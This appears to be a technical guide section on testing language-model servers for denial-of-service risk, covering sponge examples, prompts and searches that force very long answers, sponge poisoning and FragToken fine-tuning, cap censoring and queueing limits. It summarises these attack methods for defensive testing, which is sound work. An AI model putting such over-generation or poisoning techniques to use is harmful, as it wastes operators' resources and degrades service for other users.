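|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging grammar (CoLA) | 50 | 1.86× | 2.06× | 1.27× |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | 50 | 1.95× | 2.16× | 1.30× |
| Resolving pronouns (WSC) | 50 | 13.50× | 26.64× | 20.56× |
| English to French | 15 | 2.72× | 4.32× | 3.89× |
| English to German, 2016 model | 15 | 1.55× | 27.84× | 24.18× |
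| English to German, 2018 model | 15 | 1.36× | 30.81× | 26.49× |
| English to Russian, 2019 model | 15 | 2.76× | 26.43× | 22.85× |

On the three classification tasks, random text took at least half as much energy to process as the sponge examples. The classification models generate no text, so the extra energy use probably comes from the number of input tokens. On the German models, random text took at most 1.55 times as much energy as ordinary text, while sponge examples took about 30 times as much. Most of that increase probably came from longer output.

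On the simulated chip, the sponge examples for the German and Russian models used between 47,900 and 49,600 millijoules, with a standard deviation of 0.06 or less within each model. Such uniform energy use would make sense if every translation ran until it hit the output limit. In that case, the factor of 30 mainly reflects how far the limit exceeded the length of a normal translation, and a lower limit would have reduced that factor.

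The factor also depends on the baseline. For the 2016 German model, the paper reports a 24-fold increase in GPU time in one experiment and a 43-fold increase in another. Compared with the first experiment, the sponge examples in the second took about 15% longer, while the ordinary text took over a third less time. Testers should publish the absolute times for both kinds of input along with the ratio.

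Blind attacks were much weaker. Sponge examples found on the 2016 German model made three other translation models take 1.6 to 3.3 times as long on the GPU. For images, the best attacks raised energy use on the simulated chip by only 1 to 3% for most networks. This effect was too small to measure on the GPU, where readings had a standard deviation of over 15%. On the CPU, detecting a difference of 1.5% took 100 to 300 measurements of each kind of image.

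### The test on a commercial translator

Shumailov and colleagues also ran the search against Microsoft's Azure Translator, using only response time as a guide. They ran it four times with inputs fixed at 50 characters, sending about 200,000 queries in total. The slowest responses took about six seconds, against an average of one millisecond for ordinary text, and the paper's claim of a 6,000-fold slowdown comes from this comparison. Some translations ran to thousands of characters. The team reported the problem to Microsoft.

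The six seconds are good evidence that a short input could occupy the service for a long time. The factor of 6,000 is less reliable because it compares a maximum with an average, and the average is surprisingly low. On the team's own GPU, translation models took roughly 50 to 250 milliseconds on short ordinary text. Azure may have had much faster hardware or answered some ordinary queries from a cache. The team suspected caching because slow inputs became fast when sent again. Against a baseline of 50 to 250 milliseconds, six seconds would be a slowdown of 24 to 120 times, which is much closer to the laboratory results.

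Later papers repeat these figures with varying care. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (Raptis and Stratigopoulos, 2026) reports increases of roughly 30 times for language models and from about one millisecond to several seconds for the translator. Both figures match the original paper, but the first holds for only four of the seven tasks in its table. The 2026 paper also says that sponge examples preserve the model's predicted class, but the original search selected inputs only for their cost and did not require this.

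Shumailov and colleagues reported larger increases in the first version of their paper, up to about 200 times in energy and 70 times in latency. That version had no Azure test. The 70-fold slowdown came from the pronoun task with inputs of size 100, twice the largest size in the final version. Schneier on Security's *Availability Attacks against Neural Networks* quotes an early claim of slowdowns of over 100 times.

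### What applies to current language models

Inputs with the same number of characters can still differ in their number of tokens. Providers that limit and bill by the token already account for this, so the difference matters mainly where an application in front of the model checks only characters or file size. Output length also still varies, and current models can write far more than the translation models of 2020. The next section covers tests for output length.

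Zeros affect cost mostly in systems other than language models running on ordinary GPUs. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that ordinary GPU software generally doesn't skip scattered zeros. Many current language models, including Qwen3-8B, also use smooth functions instead of ReLU and so produce few exact zeros. The effect is larger on chips built for spiking networks, in which a neuron uses energy mainly when it fires. Raptis and Stratigopoulos increased the number of operations in such networks by 1.5 to 2.6 times, nearly always without changing the answer.

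Some models adjust how much computation they do during a run, so an input's content can matter as well as its length. Gu and colleagues list networks that stop early on easy inputs, models that drop unimportant tokens, and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to selected parts of the network. Testers of these models can't assume that two prompts with equal token counts use the same resources.

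An attacker can also build the extra computation into the model. In sponge poisoning, which Cinà and colleagues introduced, an attacker who controls part of the training makes the network produce fewer zero activations on every input while keeping its accuracy. Ordinary users' inputs then trigger the extra computation, so the attacker doesn't need to send any.

That version depends on hardware that skips zeros, but in *FragToken*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related method that works on current language models. A model can write the same word as one token or as several shorter ones, and they fine-tuned four open models to prefer the shorter ones. The models used 1.99 to 2.46 times as many tokens on average for the same text, with little loss of accuracy. When they trained one model to split its text as finely as possible, the ratio rose to 4.11, but average accuracy fell from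 82% to 72%.

A sweep with output fixed at 64 tokens would not show that a model is generating more tokens than the text of its answer requires, because each token still takes the normal time. The tester can detect this by retokenizing the finished answer and comparing the count with the number of tokens the model generated.

### Typical cost and worst case

A sweep over ordinary text estimates the resources that requests of each length typically use, which helps operators plan capacity, but it is a poor guide to the most a request of that length can use. On the simulated chip, the 2018 German model used an average of 1,624 millijoules on ordinary sentences, with a standard deviation of 353. The sponge examples used 49,618 millijoules, 136 standard deviations above that average. An operator could not have predicted that figure from any percentile of the ordinary results, and more repetitions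 would only have made the estimate of typical energy use more precise.

A search has the opposite limitation. It keeps only slow or energy-intensive inputs, so its results don't show how often such inputs occur or how long most users wait. An operator who bought hardware as if every request were a sponge example would buy far too much. The two tests therefore need separate results, preferably from the same machine, because Shumailov and colleagues found that time and energy sometimes differed by up to a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations.

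### What a failed search can support

If a search finds no inputs that use unusually large amounts of resources, the model may be safe or the search may be weak. In the image experiments on MobileNet, a small network for phones, the genetic algorithm was a weak search. Its images used slightly less energy than ordinary photographs, while the gradient search found images that used about 3% more. A tester with only the genetic algorithm's result might have concluded that no image could raise energy use.

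Müller and Quiring rebuilt both search methods and found that simpler methods sometimes did better. They measured the share of values that remained above zero after ReLU. On ResNet-18, an image classifier, the genetic search reached 0.668 and the gradient search 0.672. Nearly uniform images, which took a fraction of the effort to make, reached 0.710, and choosing the 100 best photographs from a collection of 50,000 gave 0.680. The two searches did slightly better than these simpler methods on some other networks.

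A search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible text inputs. There are about 10⁹⁹ strings of 50 keyboard characters, and the Azure test used 200,000 queries. But if 3,000 randomly chosen requests all stay below a resource-use threshold, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 requests from the same source would exceed it. This helps estimate the risk of accidental overuse, but not the risk from an attacker, who doesn't choose requests at random.

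A failed search is better evidence if the same method finds expensive inputs on a model known to have them. The tester should also report the number of queries, the starting inputs and whether several independent runs ended at a similar cost. Agreement between runs still isn't proof, because they may all have missed the same kind of input. Gu and colleagues use "worst case" only for a maximum established by proof or exhaustive search, and by that standard most published attacks have found expensive inputs but haven't established the worst case.

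Shumailov and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the share of nonzero values in each image network, which shows how much the search could have missed. For DenseNet-121, the bound was 0.829 and the best search reached 0.826, so the true maximum was at most 0.003 higher. For ResNet-18, the bound was 0.981 and the search reached only 0.896, and the true maximum could be anywhere between them.

Token limits provide a similar bound for a standard language model. If computation depends almost entirely on the number of tokens, the tester can send the longest allowed prompt, make the server ignore the end marker so that the answer reaches its maximum length, and measure the resource use. This gives the approximate maximum for one request on that server without a search for sponge examples. If the operator can tolerate that maximum, the safety claim doesn't depend on whether a search failed.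 If not, a search can show how easily a short or ordinary-looking request reaches the maximum, but a failed search doesn't justify keeping the current token limits.

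## Tests of short prompts that produce very long answers

A prompt-length sweep holds output length fixed, even though output length can vary more than anything else in ordinary use. The user sets the prompt's length, but the answer's length depends largely on the model, up to the output cap, which is the maximum number of tokens the operator or tester allows.

Prompt length can therefore be a poor guide to how much time and memory a request takes. On the 48 GB card from the prompt-length sweep, Qwen3-8B would take about 143 seconds to write 5,000 tokens in reply to a 100-token prompt. It would take about 11 seconds to give a one-token answer to a 32,768-token prompt, even though that needs roughly ten times as much arithmetic. The short prompt's KV cache grows to 0.75 GB, against 4.8 GB for the long one, but the server has to hold it for much longer. If the server reserves the long prompt's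 cache throughout prefill, memory use added up over time is about 55 gigabyte-seconds for the short prompt and 53 for the long one, but a limit on prompt length would stop only the long one.

One request can occupy a place in a server's batch for 143 seconds, but the server can decode other answers on the same GPU during that time.

### Plain requests for long answers

In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid (2026) tested whether an ordinary user can cause very long answers with plain text, without having access to the model's weights or trying to get around its safety rules. They had GPT-4o write more than 300 prompts for each of nine strategies, then sampled 100 per strategy. The table describes the strategies in general terms and gives the lowest and highest refusal rates among the nine models tested.

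| Strategy | What the prompt asks for | Effect on length | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit forced length | A very large stated number of words or items | Often reached the cap | 10–82% |
| Tokenizer stress | Text that takes unusually many tokens to write | Often reached the cap | 7–61% |
| Quote | A long public-domain text in full | Long tail | 5–81% |
| Infinite generation | Writing with no stopping point | Long tail | 1–10% |
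| Recursive details | A list with several layers of detail per item | Long tail | 0–24% |
| Change forms | Existing content in another format | Moderate | 6–70% |
| Implicit large enumeration | Every member of a huge category | Moderate | 45–93% |
| Roleplay simulation | Extended scenes between characters | Moderate | 0–1% |
| Stepwise explanation | Every step of a long procedure | Moderate | 0–10% |

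Each model answered each prompt four times, with a cap of 5,000 output tokens. This gave 3,600 answers per model to the test prompts and 400 to ordinary prompts from OASST2, a public collection of conversations with assistants. Feiglin and colleagues report the distribution of answer lengths and the cap-saturation rate, which is the share of answers that reach 1,000, 3,000 or 5,000 tokens. All nine models wrote longer answers to the test prompts than to the ordinary prompts, and answers to the ordinary prompts rarely reached 1,000 tokens.

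Models with high refusal rates could still write very long answers, because the judge, GPT-5-mini, counted partial answers as refusals. Several models wrote nearly 5,000 tokens in answers it labelled as refusals. Some apologised that the task was too long, offered a short version and then wrote thousands of tokens. Refusals of implicit large enumeration were mostly brief, often under 1,000 tokens.

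Feiglin and colleagues also tested a mitigation, a fixed sentence asking for a concise and precise response. It shortened answers to the overflow prompts on most models, but it worked better on roleplay and infinite generation than on tokenizer stress. It had a strong effect on the Qwen models, while GPT-5 still wrote long answers. In one version of the abstract, they claim fewer capped answers for all strategies on most models, but in the version on the journal's record, they claim this only for "several strategies".

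The reminder also affects people who send ordinary prompts. The next table gives the mean length of answers to the OASST2 prompts and the share the judge considered full answers, without and with the reminder. Its second column shows how often each model refused the forced-length prompts.

| Model | Refusals, forced length | Mean tokens, ordinary prompts | Full answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93% → 94% |
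| Claude Sonnet | 28% | 310 → 112 | 90% → 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 647 → 51 | 93% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15% | 465 → 150 | 63% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 453 → 146 | 62% → 48% |
| Qwen3 8B | 54% | 1,301 → 152 | 86% → 46% |
| Qwen3 4B | 82% | 796 → 108 | 89% → 55% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78% | 454 → 148 | 64% → 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23% | 950 → 70 | 78% → 33% |

On eight of the nine models, the reminder shortened answers by 64 to 93% and reduced the share of full answers, mostly by turning them into partial ones. The quality scores deserve some caution because the judge's instructions, as the paper prints them, include the model's answer but not the user's question, and without the question a short answer may look incomplete. The team checked 100 judgments by hand and reports high agreement. Anyone repeating the test also has to choose whether to put the reminder before the prompt, as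 in the paper's text, or after it, as in its formula.

### Searching for prompts that delay the end

Most of the BenchOverflow prompts could plausibly come up in ordinary use. Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, instead searched for short strings of words that make a model keep writing without asking for a long answer. Both of their attack methods are black-box, so they rely on the model's output and not its weights, though they do require knowledge of how the model splits text into tokens. EOGen runs an evolutionary search over strings of three to seven tokens, similar to the genetic algorithm used for sponge examples, with about 10,000 queries per run. RL-GOAL uses reinforcement learning to train a small network to write a prefix of up to 64 tokens, with higher rewards for longer answers.

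The benchmark's main measure, the over-generation factor, is the number of output tokens divided by the length of the model's context window. A run succeeds at level 1, 2 or 4 if the answer is at least that many times as long as the window. A run *stalls* if it reaches the output cap without an end marker. The benchmark also records wall-clock time and the number of tokens after the last new eight-token phrase, to detect whether the model has begun to repeat itself.

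On Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model with a context window of 4,096 tokens, EOGen's prompts reached level 2 in 25.2% of runs, compared with 5.2% for random strings of three to seven words. On the other two models, EOGen did little or no better than random words. With Llama 2 7B, EOGen reached level 2 in 4.5% of runs and random words in 4.6%. With DeepSeek-Coder 7B, EOGen reached level 1 in 13.3% of runs and random words in 16.3%. These results contradict the paper's claim that EOGen beats every baseline on all three models. Only the comparison with random words shows this, because EOGen looks successful on all three models when compared with ordinary instructions, which reached level 1 in about 5% of runs.

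RL-GOAL had a larger effect. Over 1,000 runs per model, it raised the stall rate from 0.2% to 28.7% on Llama 2 7B, the model it trained on, and from 2.3% to 46.0% on Phi-3-mini. It never stalled Llama 2 13B Chat, although that model's average answer grew from 369 to 2,055 tokens. When Manu and colleagues replaced the trained network with one that chose tokens at random, the stall rate on Llama 2 7B fell to 0.4%, so the training accounts for nearly all of the stalls.

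These results are weak evidence about current chat services. All the models were small and already old in 2025, and the tests used plain text completion. Several of the models had no chat training, so they had never learned to stop at the end of a reply. Deployed services also normally wrap the user's text in a chat format, which could make a prefix found without one less effective.

### What counts as a success

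BenchOverflow's thresholds are fixed token counts, while the over-generation factor divides the answer's length by the model's context window. The factor therefore makes models with long windows look safe. An answer of 5,000 tokens reaches BenchOverflow's highest threshold on any model. For Phi-3-mini, the factor is 1.2, which counts as a success at level 1. For Qwen3-8B with its configured window of 40,960 tokens, the factor is only 0.12, although the answer occupies the server for over two minutes.

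This measure also depends on software that lets a model write past its context window. Manu and colleagues used such software and set the cap at four times the window for most tests. vLLM ends a request when the prompt and answer together fill the window, so on a vLLM server the factor could never reach 1 and every attack would count as a failure.

The measures can give opposite results for the same experiment. On Pythia 6.9B, RL-GOAL raised the average answer length from 1,671 to 3,113 tokens but lowered the stall rate from 1.8% to 0.3%. An operator worried about average load would consider the attack successful, but one worried only about answers that never end would not.

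People also disagree about whether a long answer is a failure when the user asked for one. A model that writes 1,000 items on request has followed its instructions, and a publisher or programmer may want that output. Feiglin and colleagues count such answers because they use as much computing time whatever the user's motive. That is reasonable for measuring exposure, but it doesn't make the nine strategies equally worrying. A long answer to a request for three lines would be better evidence of a fault in the model than a long answer to a request for a book, which mainly raises the question of how much the operator wants to allow.

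### What the 250-fold claim measures

*Crabs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoDoS, a black-box method that uses one language model to write and revise prompts for another. They count a prompt as effective when the answer reaches the cap on its length, which was 16,384 tokens for GPT models, 4,096 for Gemma models and 8,192 for the rest. They claim in the abstract that AutoDoS increases latency by more than 250 times, and they repeat the figure in the version published in 2025 in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The figure comes from one of four models in a simulated service on two Nvidia RTX 4090s, consumer graphics cards with 24 GB of memory each.

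| Model family | Reported latency, ordinary requests | Reported latency, AutoDoS | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral | 0.586 | 147.291 | 251 |
| Qwen | 0.769 | 81.134 | 106 |
| Llama | 1.430 | 148.478 | 104 |
| Gemma | 4.632 | 93.772 | 20 |

Most of the gap between Ministral's and Gemma's latency ratios comes from their different baselines. Gemma's ordinary latency was about eight times Ministral's, while their latencies under AutoDoS differed by a factor of only 1.6. Measured against Gemma's baseline, Ministral's ratio would be 32.

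The reported latency is the average time between completed requests, since in every row it equals one divided by the throughput listed beside it. When a server runs requests together, this can be far shorter than the delay a user experiences. The paper gives no unit for these latencies, but seconds fit its other timings. If the Ministral test used that model's cap of 8,192 tokens, a latency of 147 seconds means about 56 tokens per second. At that speed, the 0.586 seconds reported for ordinary answers is enough for only about 33 tokens, so those answers were either very short or running many at a time. The 250-fold figure is best read as a fall in the rate at which the server completed requests.

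Other figures in the paper are much smaller. Total access time rose from 15.4 to 277.2 seconds, a factor of 18, though the paper doesn't specify whether these times are for the attack requests or for other users' requests. Answers were more than seven times as long as normal, and single requests took more than five times as long on average. These ratios may all be correct, but they measure different things.

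The AutoDoS prompts are also long. The printed example contains 25 detailed questions, and those shown in full are about 150 words each, so the whole prompt probably has several thousand tokens. An answer of 16,384 tokens would then be only three or four times as long as its prompt. The answers address the task, so they are hard to detect by looking for repetition or nonsense.

As with the sponge examples, the cap limits the amplification ratio, which is the resources used by a test request divided by those used by an ordinary one. In BenchOverflow, GPT-5 averaged 1,933 tokens on ordinary prompts, so with a cap of 5,000 tokens its output could grow at most 2.6 times longer. Claude Sonnet averaged 310 tokens, so its output could grow up to 16 times longer. A model that is always wordy would therefore look safer by this measure. Testers should publish absolute resource use along with the cap,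 the server and the number of requests running at once.

### Answers cut off at the cap

When the cap ends a run at 5,000 tokens, the tester knows only that the full answer would have been at least that long. Statisticians call such a measurement censored. Treating it as a finished answer of 5,000 tokens makes the average length too low.

Suppose a test caps answers at 5,000 tokens. Seven of ten runs finish at 200, 300, 400, 600, 900, 1,500 and 2,500 tokens, and the other three reach the cap. The mean is 2,140. If the three capped answers would have ended at 8,000, 12,000 and 40,000 tokens, the true mean is 6,640, more than three times as high. The median is 1,200 in both cases because fewer than half the runs reached the cap. Leaving out the capped runs underestimates the mean even more, at 914.

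RL-GOAL's results on Phi-3-mini show the same problem on a larger scale. Answers averaged 11,061 tokens, and 46% of runs reached the cap of 16,384, so the answers that finished averaged about 6,500. If every capped run had continued to twice the cap, the overall average would have been about 18,600, and the data don't rule out a much higher figure.

A survival curve shows the share of answers that were still going at each length, up to the token cap. In the ten-run example, 50% of answers continue past 1,000 tokens, 30% continue past 3,000, and 30% reach 5,000. The curve has to stop at that cap, and the tester should label its last point as the share that reached it. BenchOverflow's three saturation rates are three points on such a curve.

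The tester can still include runs that had a lower cap. Suppose ten more runs had a cap of 1,000 tokens and four of them reached it. Across all 20 runs, nine reached 1,000 tokens, or 45%. Of the five that could continue past 1,000, three reached 5,000, or 60%. The estimated share of answers that reach 5,000 tokens is 45% × 60% = 27%. Dividing three by 20 would give only 15%, because it treats the four runs stopped by the lower cap as if they had ended on their own. This multiplication is the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients leave a study early. It requires that the choice of cap was unrelated to how long the answer would have been.

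Caps also distort measures of consistency. Feiglin and colleagues found that most models gave answers of similar length each time they received the same prompt, while the lengths for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 8B and the two Llama models sometimes varied by more than 1,000 tokens. Some of this consistency may come from the cap, because four runs that all stop at a 5,000-token cap have a standard deviation of zero, even if one would have ended at 6,000 tokens and another at 60,000.

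A tester also learns less from repeated runs of one prompt than from runs of different prompts. A saturation rate of 30% from 400 independent answers has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. If those answers come from 100 prompts run four times each, and the four answers to each prompt are nearly identical, the effective sample is closer to 100 and the margin is about 9 points. With an open model, the tester can learn more by resuming the capped runs where they stopped instead of restarting the whole test with a higher cap.

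### Adding output length to a sweep

The tester can measure the time long answers take by running a grid of prompt and answer lengths. For each cell, the server ignores the end marker and produces a set number of tokens. The table gives predicted times in seconds for Qwen3-8B on the 48 GB card, with one request at a time. Each prediction is the prefill time plus 28 milliseconds per output token, with the per-token time increasing by 0.9% for every 1,000 tokens already in the cache.

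| Prompt tokens | 64 output tokens | 1,024 output tokens | 8,192 output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.8 | 29 | 238 |
| 4,096 | 2.7 | 31 | 247 |
| 32,768 | 13 | 48 | 317 |

Making the prompt 256 times as long raises the time about sevenfold (first column), while making the answer 128 times as long raises it 130-fold (first row). Each output token also takes longer after a long prompt. The bottom-right cell uses the full configured window of 40,960 tokens. Running every cell five times would take about 77 minutes.

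The grid measures the resources the server uses at each answer length, but not how often the model writes answers that long. To measure that, the tester needs a second series in which the model is free to stop, with results for ordinary prompts and overflow prompts reported separately. Combining the two series gives an estimate of how long requests take. If the ten-run example came from prompts of about 100 tokens, the median answer would take 34 seconds, and 30% of requests would take at least 143 seconds.

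The second series needs to vary its prompts as well as repeat them. In one AutoDoS experiment, GPT-4o wrote 16,384 tokens in reply to one prompt and 10 tokens after the researchers changed only the length requested in the prompt. A test that used a single prompt could have produced either result.

Reasoning models generate tokens that the user may never see. Each reasoning token takes a decode step and space in the KV cache, just as an answer token does, and providers commonly charge for it as output. If Qwen3-8B wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, the request would take about 58 seconds, and a tester who counted only the visible text would understate the output by a factor of 41.

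Hidden reasoning may explain why GPT-5 stands out in BenchOverflow. Feiglin and colleagues used the token counts that each provider reports, and OpenAI's count includes reasoning, so some of GPT-5's 1,933 tokens per ordinary answer were probably reasoning. A request for a concise response might shorten this reasoning less than the visible text. Providers don't all count reasoning in the same field, so the answer lengths of the closed models may not be comparable.

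The tester should record prompt, reasoning and answer tokens separately for each run and use the sum of reasoning and answer tokens as the output length. The tester should also check whether the cap covers reasoning tokens. If it does, a model can reach the cap before it begins the answer, and the tester should count the empty reply as a run that reached the cap. For Qwen3-8B, the free-running series should include runs both with and without thinking mode.

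Even easy questions can lead to long reasoning. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues found that models gave needlessly long responses to basic arithmetic. An attacker can also cause long reasoning indirectly, by planting unrelated problems in documents that a model reads. Feiglin and colleagues cite work in which this slowed the model's responses by a factor of 18 on one set of questions and 46 on another.

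Srivastava and colleagues combine accuracy and token efficiency into one score, using the harmonic mean. The score is useful for choosing a model, but it can hide the inefficient token use that a resource test is meant to detect. A model with an accuracy of 0.9 and an efficiency of 0.3 scores 0.45, the same as one with 0.45 on both, although the first uses its tokens much less efficiently. The number of reasoning tokens per request, along with its survival curve, is more useful for estimating load.

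## A queueing model and the point where slowdown becomes failure

The tests so far mostly send one request at a time, so the server finishes each one before the next arrives. Real users don't wait for each other, and if their requests arrive faster than the server can complete them, a queue forms and keeps growing, even when each request alone is well within the server's limits.

Suppose a server has enough memory for five requests of 32,768 tokens, and each request holds its memory for 20 seconds. The server can complete at most 5/20 = 0.25 requests per second. If 0.30 arrive per second, the queue grows by 0.05 per second, or 180 per hour. A request that arrives at the end of the first hour waits 12 minutes for a place and then takes its normal 20 seconds, but a tester who starts the clock when a request gets its place would measure only the 20 seconds.

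Memory sets this limit only if the GPU computes fast enough. The 48 GB card from the prompt-length sweep also has room for five such requests, but it needs about 11 seconds to prefill each prompt, so it could complete at most 0.09 requests per second. The example assumes a faster GPU than that.

### Predicting the limit

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference* (Nie, Si and Zhou, 2026) derives the highest arrival rate a server can sustain when requests differ in length and their caches grow as they run.

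| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | Capacity of the KV cache, in tokens |
| s, o | Prompt tokens and output tokens of a request |
| ŝ | Tokens in each chunk of prefill |
| b̄ | Typical duration of one processing step, in seconds |
| g(s, o) | Memory a request holds, added up over all its steps |
| E[g] | Average of g over all requests |
| λ | Requests arriving per second |
| μ | Most requests the server can complete per second |
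| δ | Largest possible request (s + o) as a share of M |

In each step, a running request either processes one chunk of its prompt or produces one output token. Its cache grows by ŝ tokens per step during prefill and by one token per step during decode, and the server frees all of it at the end. Adding up the memory held at each step gives:

g(s, o) = [s(1 + s/ŝ) + 2so + o(o + 1)] / 2

A prompt of 1,024 tokens in chunks of 512, with a two-token answer, holds 512 + 1,024 + 1,025 + 1,026 = 3,587 tokens over its four steps. The server can hold at most M tokens in any step and completes 1/b̄ steps per second, so the most requests it can complete per second is:

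μ = M / (b̄ × E[g])

Nie and colleagues prove two results about this rate. If λ is greater than μ, the number of unfinished requests grows without limit, whatever order the server handles them in. If λ is less than μ(1 − δ) and the server never leaves memory unused while a waiting request would fit, the system is stable, meaning the backlog doesn't grow without limit. When the backlog is large, such a server leaves at most a fraction δ of its memory empty, because any larger gap would hold another request. Each step therefore clears at least M(1 − δ) of the outstanding demand, while arrivals add λb̄E[g] on average. If arrivals add less than the server clears, a large backlog tends to shrink.

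*Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* (Dong and Cao, 2026) derives nearly the same upper limit from a separate model. Its formula leaves out the memory a request holds during prefill. The omission changes the result by about 0.1% for Nie and colleagues' main workload, but prefill accounts for a third of the total for a 32,768-token prompt with a 64-token answer and 512-token chunks. A formula that includes prefill memory is therefore better for tests with long prompts.

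Requests can wait a long time even when a server is stable. With random arrivals, a standard queueing approximation puts the five-request server's average wait at about 6 seconds for 0.20 arrivals per second and 45 seconds for 0.24. Both rates are below the server's limit of 0.25.

### How well the prediction held up

Nie and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B under vLLM on an Nvidia A100 GPU, with a cache of about 131,000 tokens and prefill chunks of 512 tokens. For each workload they estimated b̄ from a separate set of requests, usually as the median step time, which was 34 to 43 milliseconds. They then overloaded the server and counted completions per second, leaving out the first and last 1,000 requests. The table shows requests per second. The ratios compare the range of prompt lengths with the range of answer lengths.

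| Workload | Predicted | Measured | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 3.263 | 3.387 | −3.7% |
| 2:1 | 3.956 | 3.650 | +8.4% |
| 1:2 | 2.902 | 2.969 | −2.3% |
| 2:1, then 1:2 | 3.385 | 3.137 | +7.9% |
| 8:1, b̄ without the slowest 5% of steps | 4.977 | 5.470 | −9.0% |
| 8:1, b̄ without the slowest 10% of steps | 5.862 | 5.470 | +7.2% |
| LongBench v2 (questions on long texts) | 0.561 | 0.610 | −8.0% |
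| 1:1 on eight GPUs | 25.808 | 26.710 | −3.4% |

All the errors are below 10%, as the paper claims, but their direction matters to an operator. In five rows, the GPU completed more requests than the predicted maximum. This doesn't disprove the theorem, because the prediction is only as accurate as the estimate of b̄. In the other three rows, the formula overestimated capacity. It predicts a stable queue for the 2:1 workload at 3.8 requests per second, but at the measured service rate the queue would grow by 540 requests an hour. Nie and colleagues suggest, as an example, planning for 90% of μ, which would have covered every overestimate in the table.

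The queue lengths are weaker evidence for the exact limit. On one GPU with the 1:1 workload, usually no more than five requests waited at arrival rates of 1 and 3 per second, while the queue grew almost linearly at 5, 20 and 50. Waiting times also showed overload at 4, which puts the limit between 3 and 4 requests per second. The agreement to within 10% therefore applies to throughput under overload, not to the arrival rate at which the queue starts to grow.

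### Where the assumptions break

The stability guarantee is most useful when each request uses a tiny fraction of the memory. In the 1:1 workload, δ was at most 0.024. For the server that fits only five requests, δ is 0.2, so stability is guaranteed only up to 0.20 requests per second. Between 0.20 and 0.25 requests per second, neither theorem applies, so the tester has to measure whether the server is stable.

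In the model, every step also takes the same time. This held for over 80% of steps in the 1:1 workload, but in the 8:1 workload about 30% of steps formed a long tail. Because of this tail, leaving out 10% of steps instead of 5% turned an underestimate into an overestimate. Tests with long prompts and short answers are closest to the 8:1 workload.

Nie and colleagues also assume that a server short of memory can move a request's cache elsewhere with no overhead, but servers such as vLLM often evict the request and redo its work later. *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* (2026) models this repeated work. If all requests have the same length, they tend to reach their largest size together, overflow the memory and trigger repeated evictions. Throughput can then fall by almost half when answers are long relative to prompts. In the paper's simulations, a backlog built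 up once arrivals exceeded this reduced rate, even when they were below the nominal limit.

Mixing answer lengths can prevent most of the evictions. In a test on two GPUs, one served answers of 5 and 10 tokens, the other served answers of 6 and 12, and they averaged 397 evictions each. When both served all four lengths, evictions fell to 9 and throughput rose by 30%. Giving every answer the same length is sensible in a prompt-length sweep, but in a load test it may make the server look worse than it would with real traffic. The tester should draw answer lengths from the expected traffic and report any fixed-length run separately.

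Finally, the model assumes that new requests arrive independently of the server's state. Programs that retry requests and agents that make a series of calls violate this assumption. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) proves that when work circulates among agents, the system can be unstable even if no server idles while work is waiting.

### Classifying each request

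Every request in a load test needs a label, including those that never get a response. The tester should set the latency limit before the test but keep waiting well past it, to distinguish late responses from those that never arrive.

| Outcome | Definition | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | The whole input was processed and the whole answer arrived within the limit | The answer, its token counts and the clock |
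| Cleanly refused | The server promptly returned an error and did no further work on the request | The error, then cache use afterwards |
| Truncated | Part of the input or answer is missing | Token counts and the answer's content |
| Timed out | The limit passed before the answer was complete, even if it arrived later | The client's clock |
| Out of memory | A failed memory allocation ended the request, but the server kept running | The server's log |
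| Hung | The request stopped making progress and never ended, even after the load fell | The server's log and cache use |
| Crashed | The server process ended | The process list and restart count |

If a memory shortage brings down the server, the run counts as a crash with memory as the cause. In the earlier sweep, the 40,960-token prompt filled the whole 40,960-token limit and left no room for its 64-token answer. That run counts as a clean refusal if it returned an error message, and as truncated if it returned an empty or shortened answer.

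An answer can be missing because of the network rather than the server. Anthropic's *HTTP errors* warns that some networks drop idle connections after a while, so a long request may fail without any response. Streaming the answer token by token reduces this risk and shows the tester whether the answer is progressing. With a closed API, the tester may be unable to tell a hung request from a lost connection and should then label the result "no response".

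### Failures that status codes hide

A web service returns a status code with each response, and many monitoring systems count these codes. A code of 200 means success, 400 usually means an invalid request, 429 means too many requests, and 503 means the service is unavailable. A server sends the code for a streamed answer before the answer is finished, so these systems still count a stream that later stalls as a success.

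Late answers are a common failure that status codes can hide. In a test described on the cloud company Akamai's blog, an engineer ran Qwen2.5-7B under vLLM on a GPU with 20 GB of memory. A single request produced its first token in about 250 milliseconds. Under overload, the service took 30 seconds to respond and still returned HTTP status 200, which signals success. By the definitions above, these requests count as timeouts if the limit was below 30 seconds.

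Software can also drop part of the input. According to OpenAI's reference for its programming library, the default setting returns a 400 error when input exceeds the context window, while "auto" removes items from the beginning of the conversation. A user in the forum thread *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior* reported that "auto" cut anything over about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, far below the models' stated limits. That is one person's report, but it gives testers a reason to check for truncation below the documented limit too.

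The same model can handle overlong input differently in different products. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* says that, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its API has returned an error instead of silently truncating the input, but Anthropic's *Context windows* says that chat interfaces can drop the oldest text as new text arrives. Ollama, a program for running models locally, drops the oldest messages without an error and records this only in its debugging log, according to FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of a course on Ollama.

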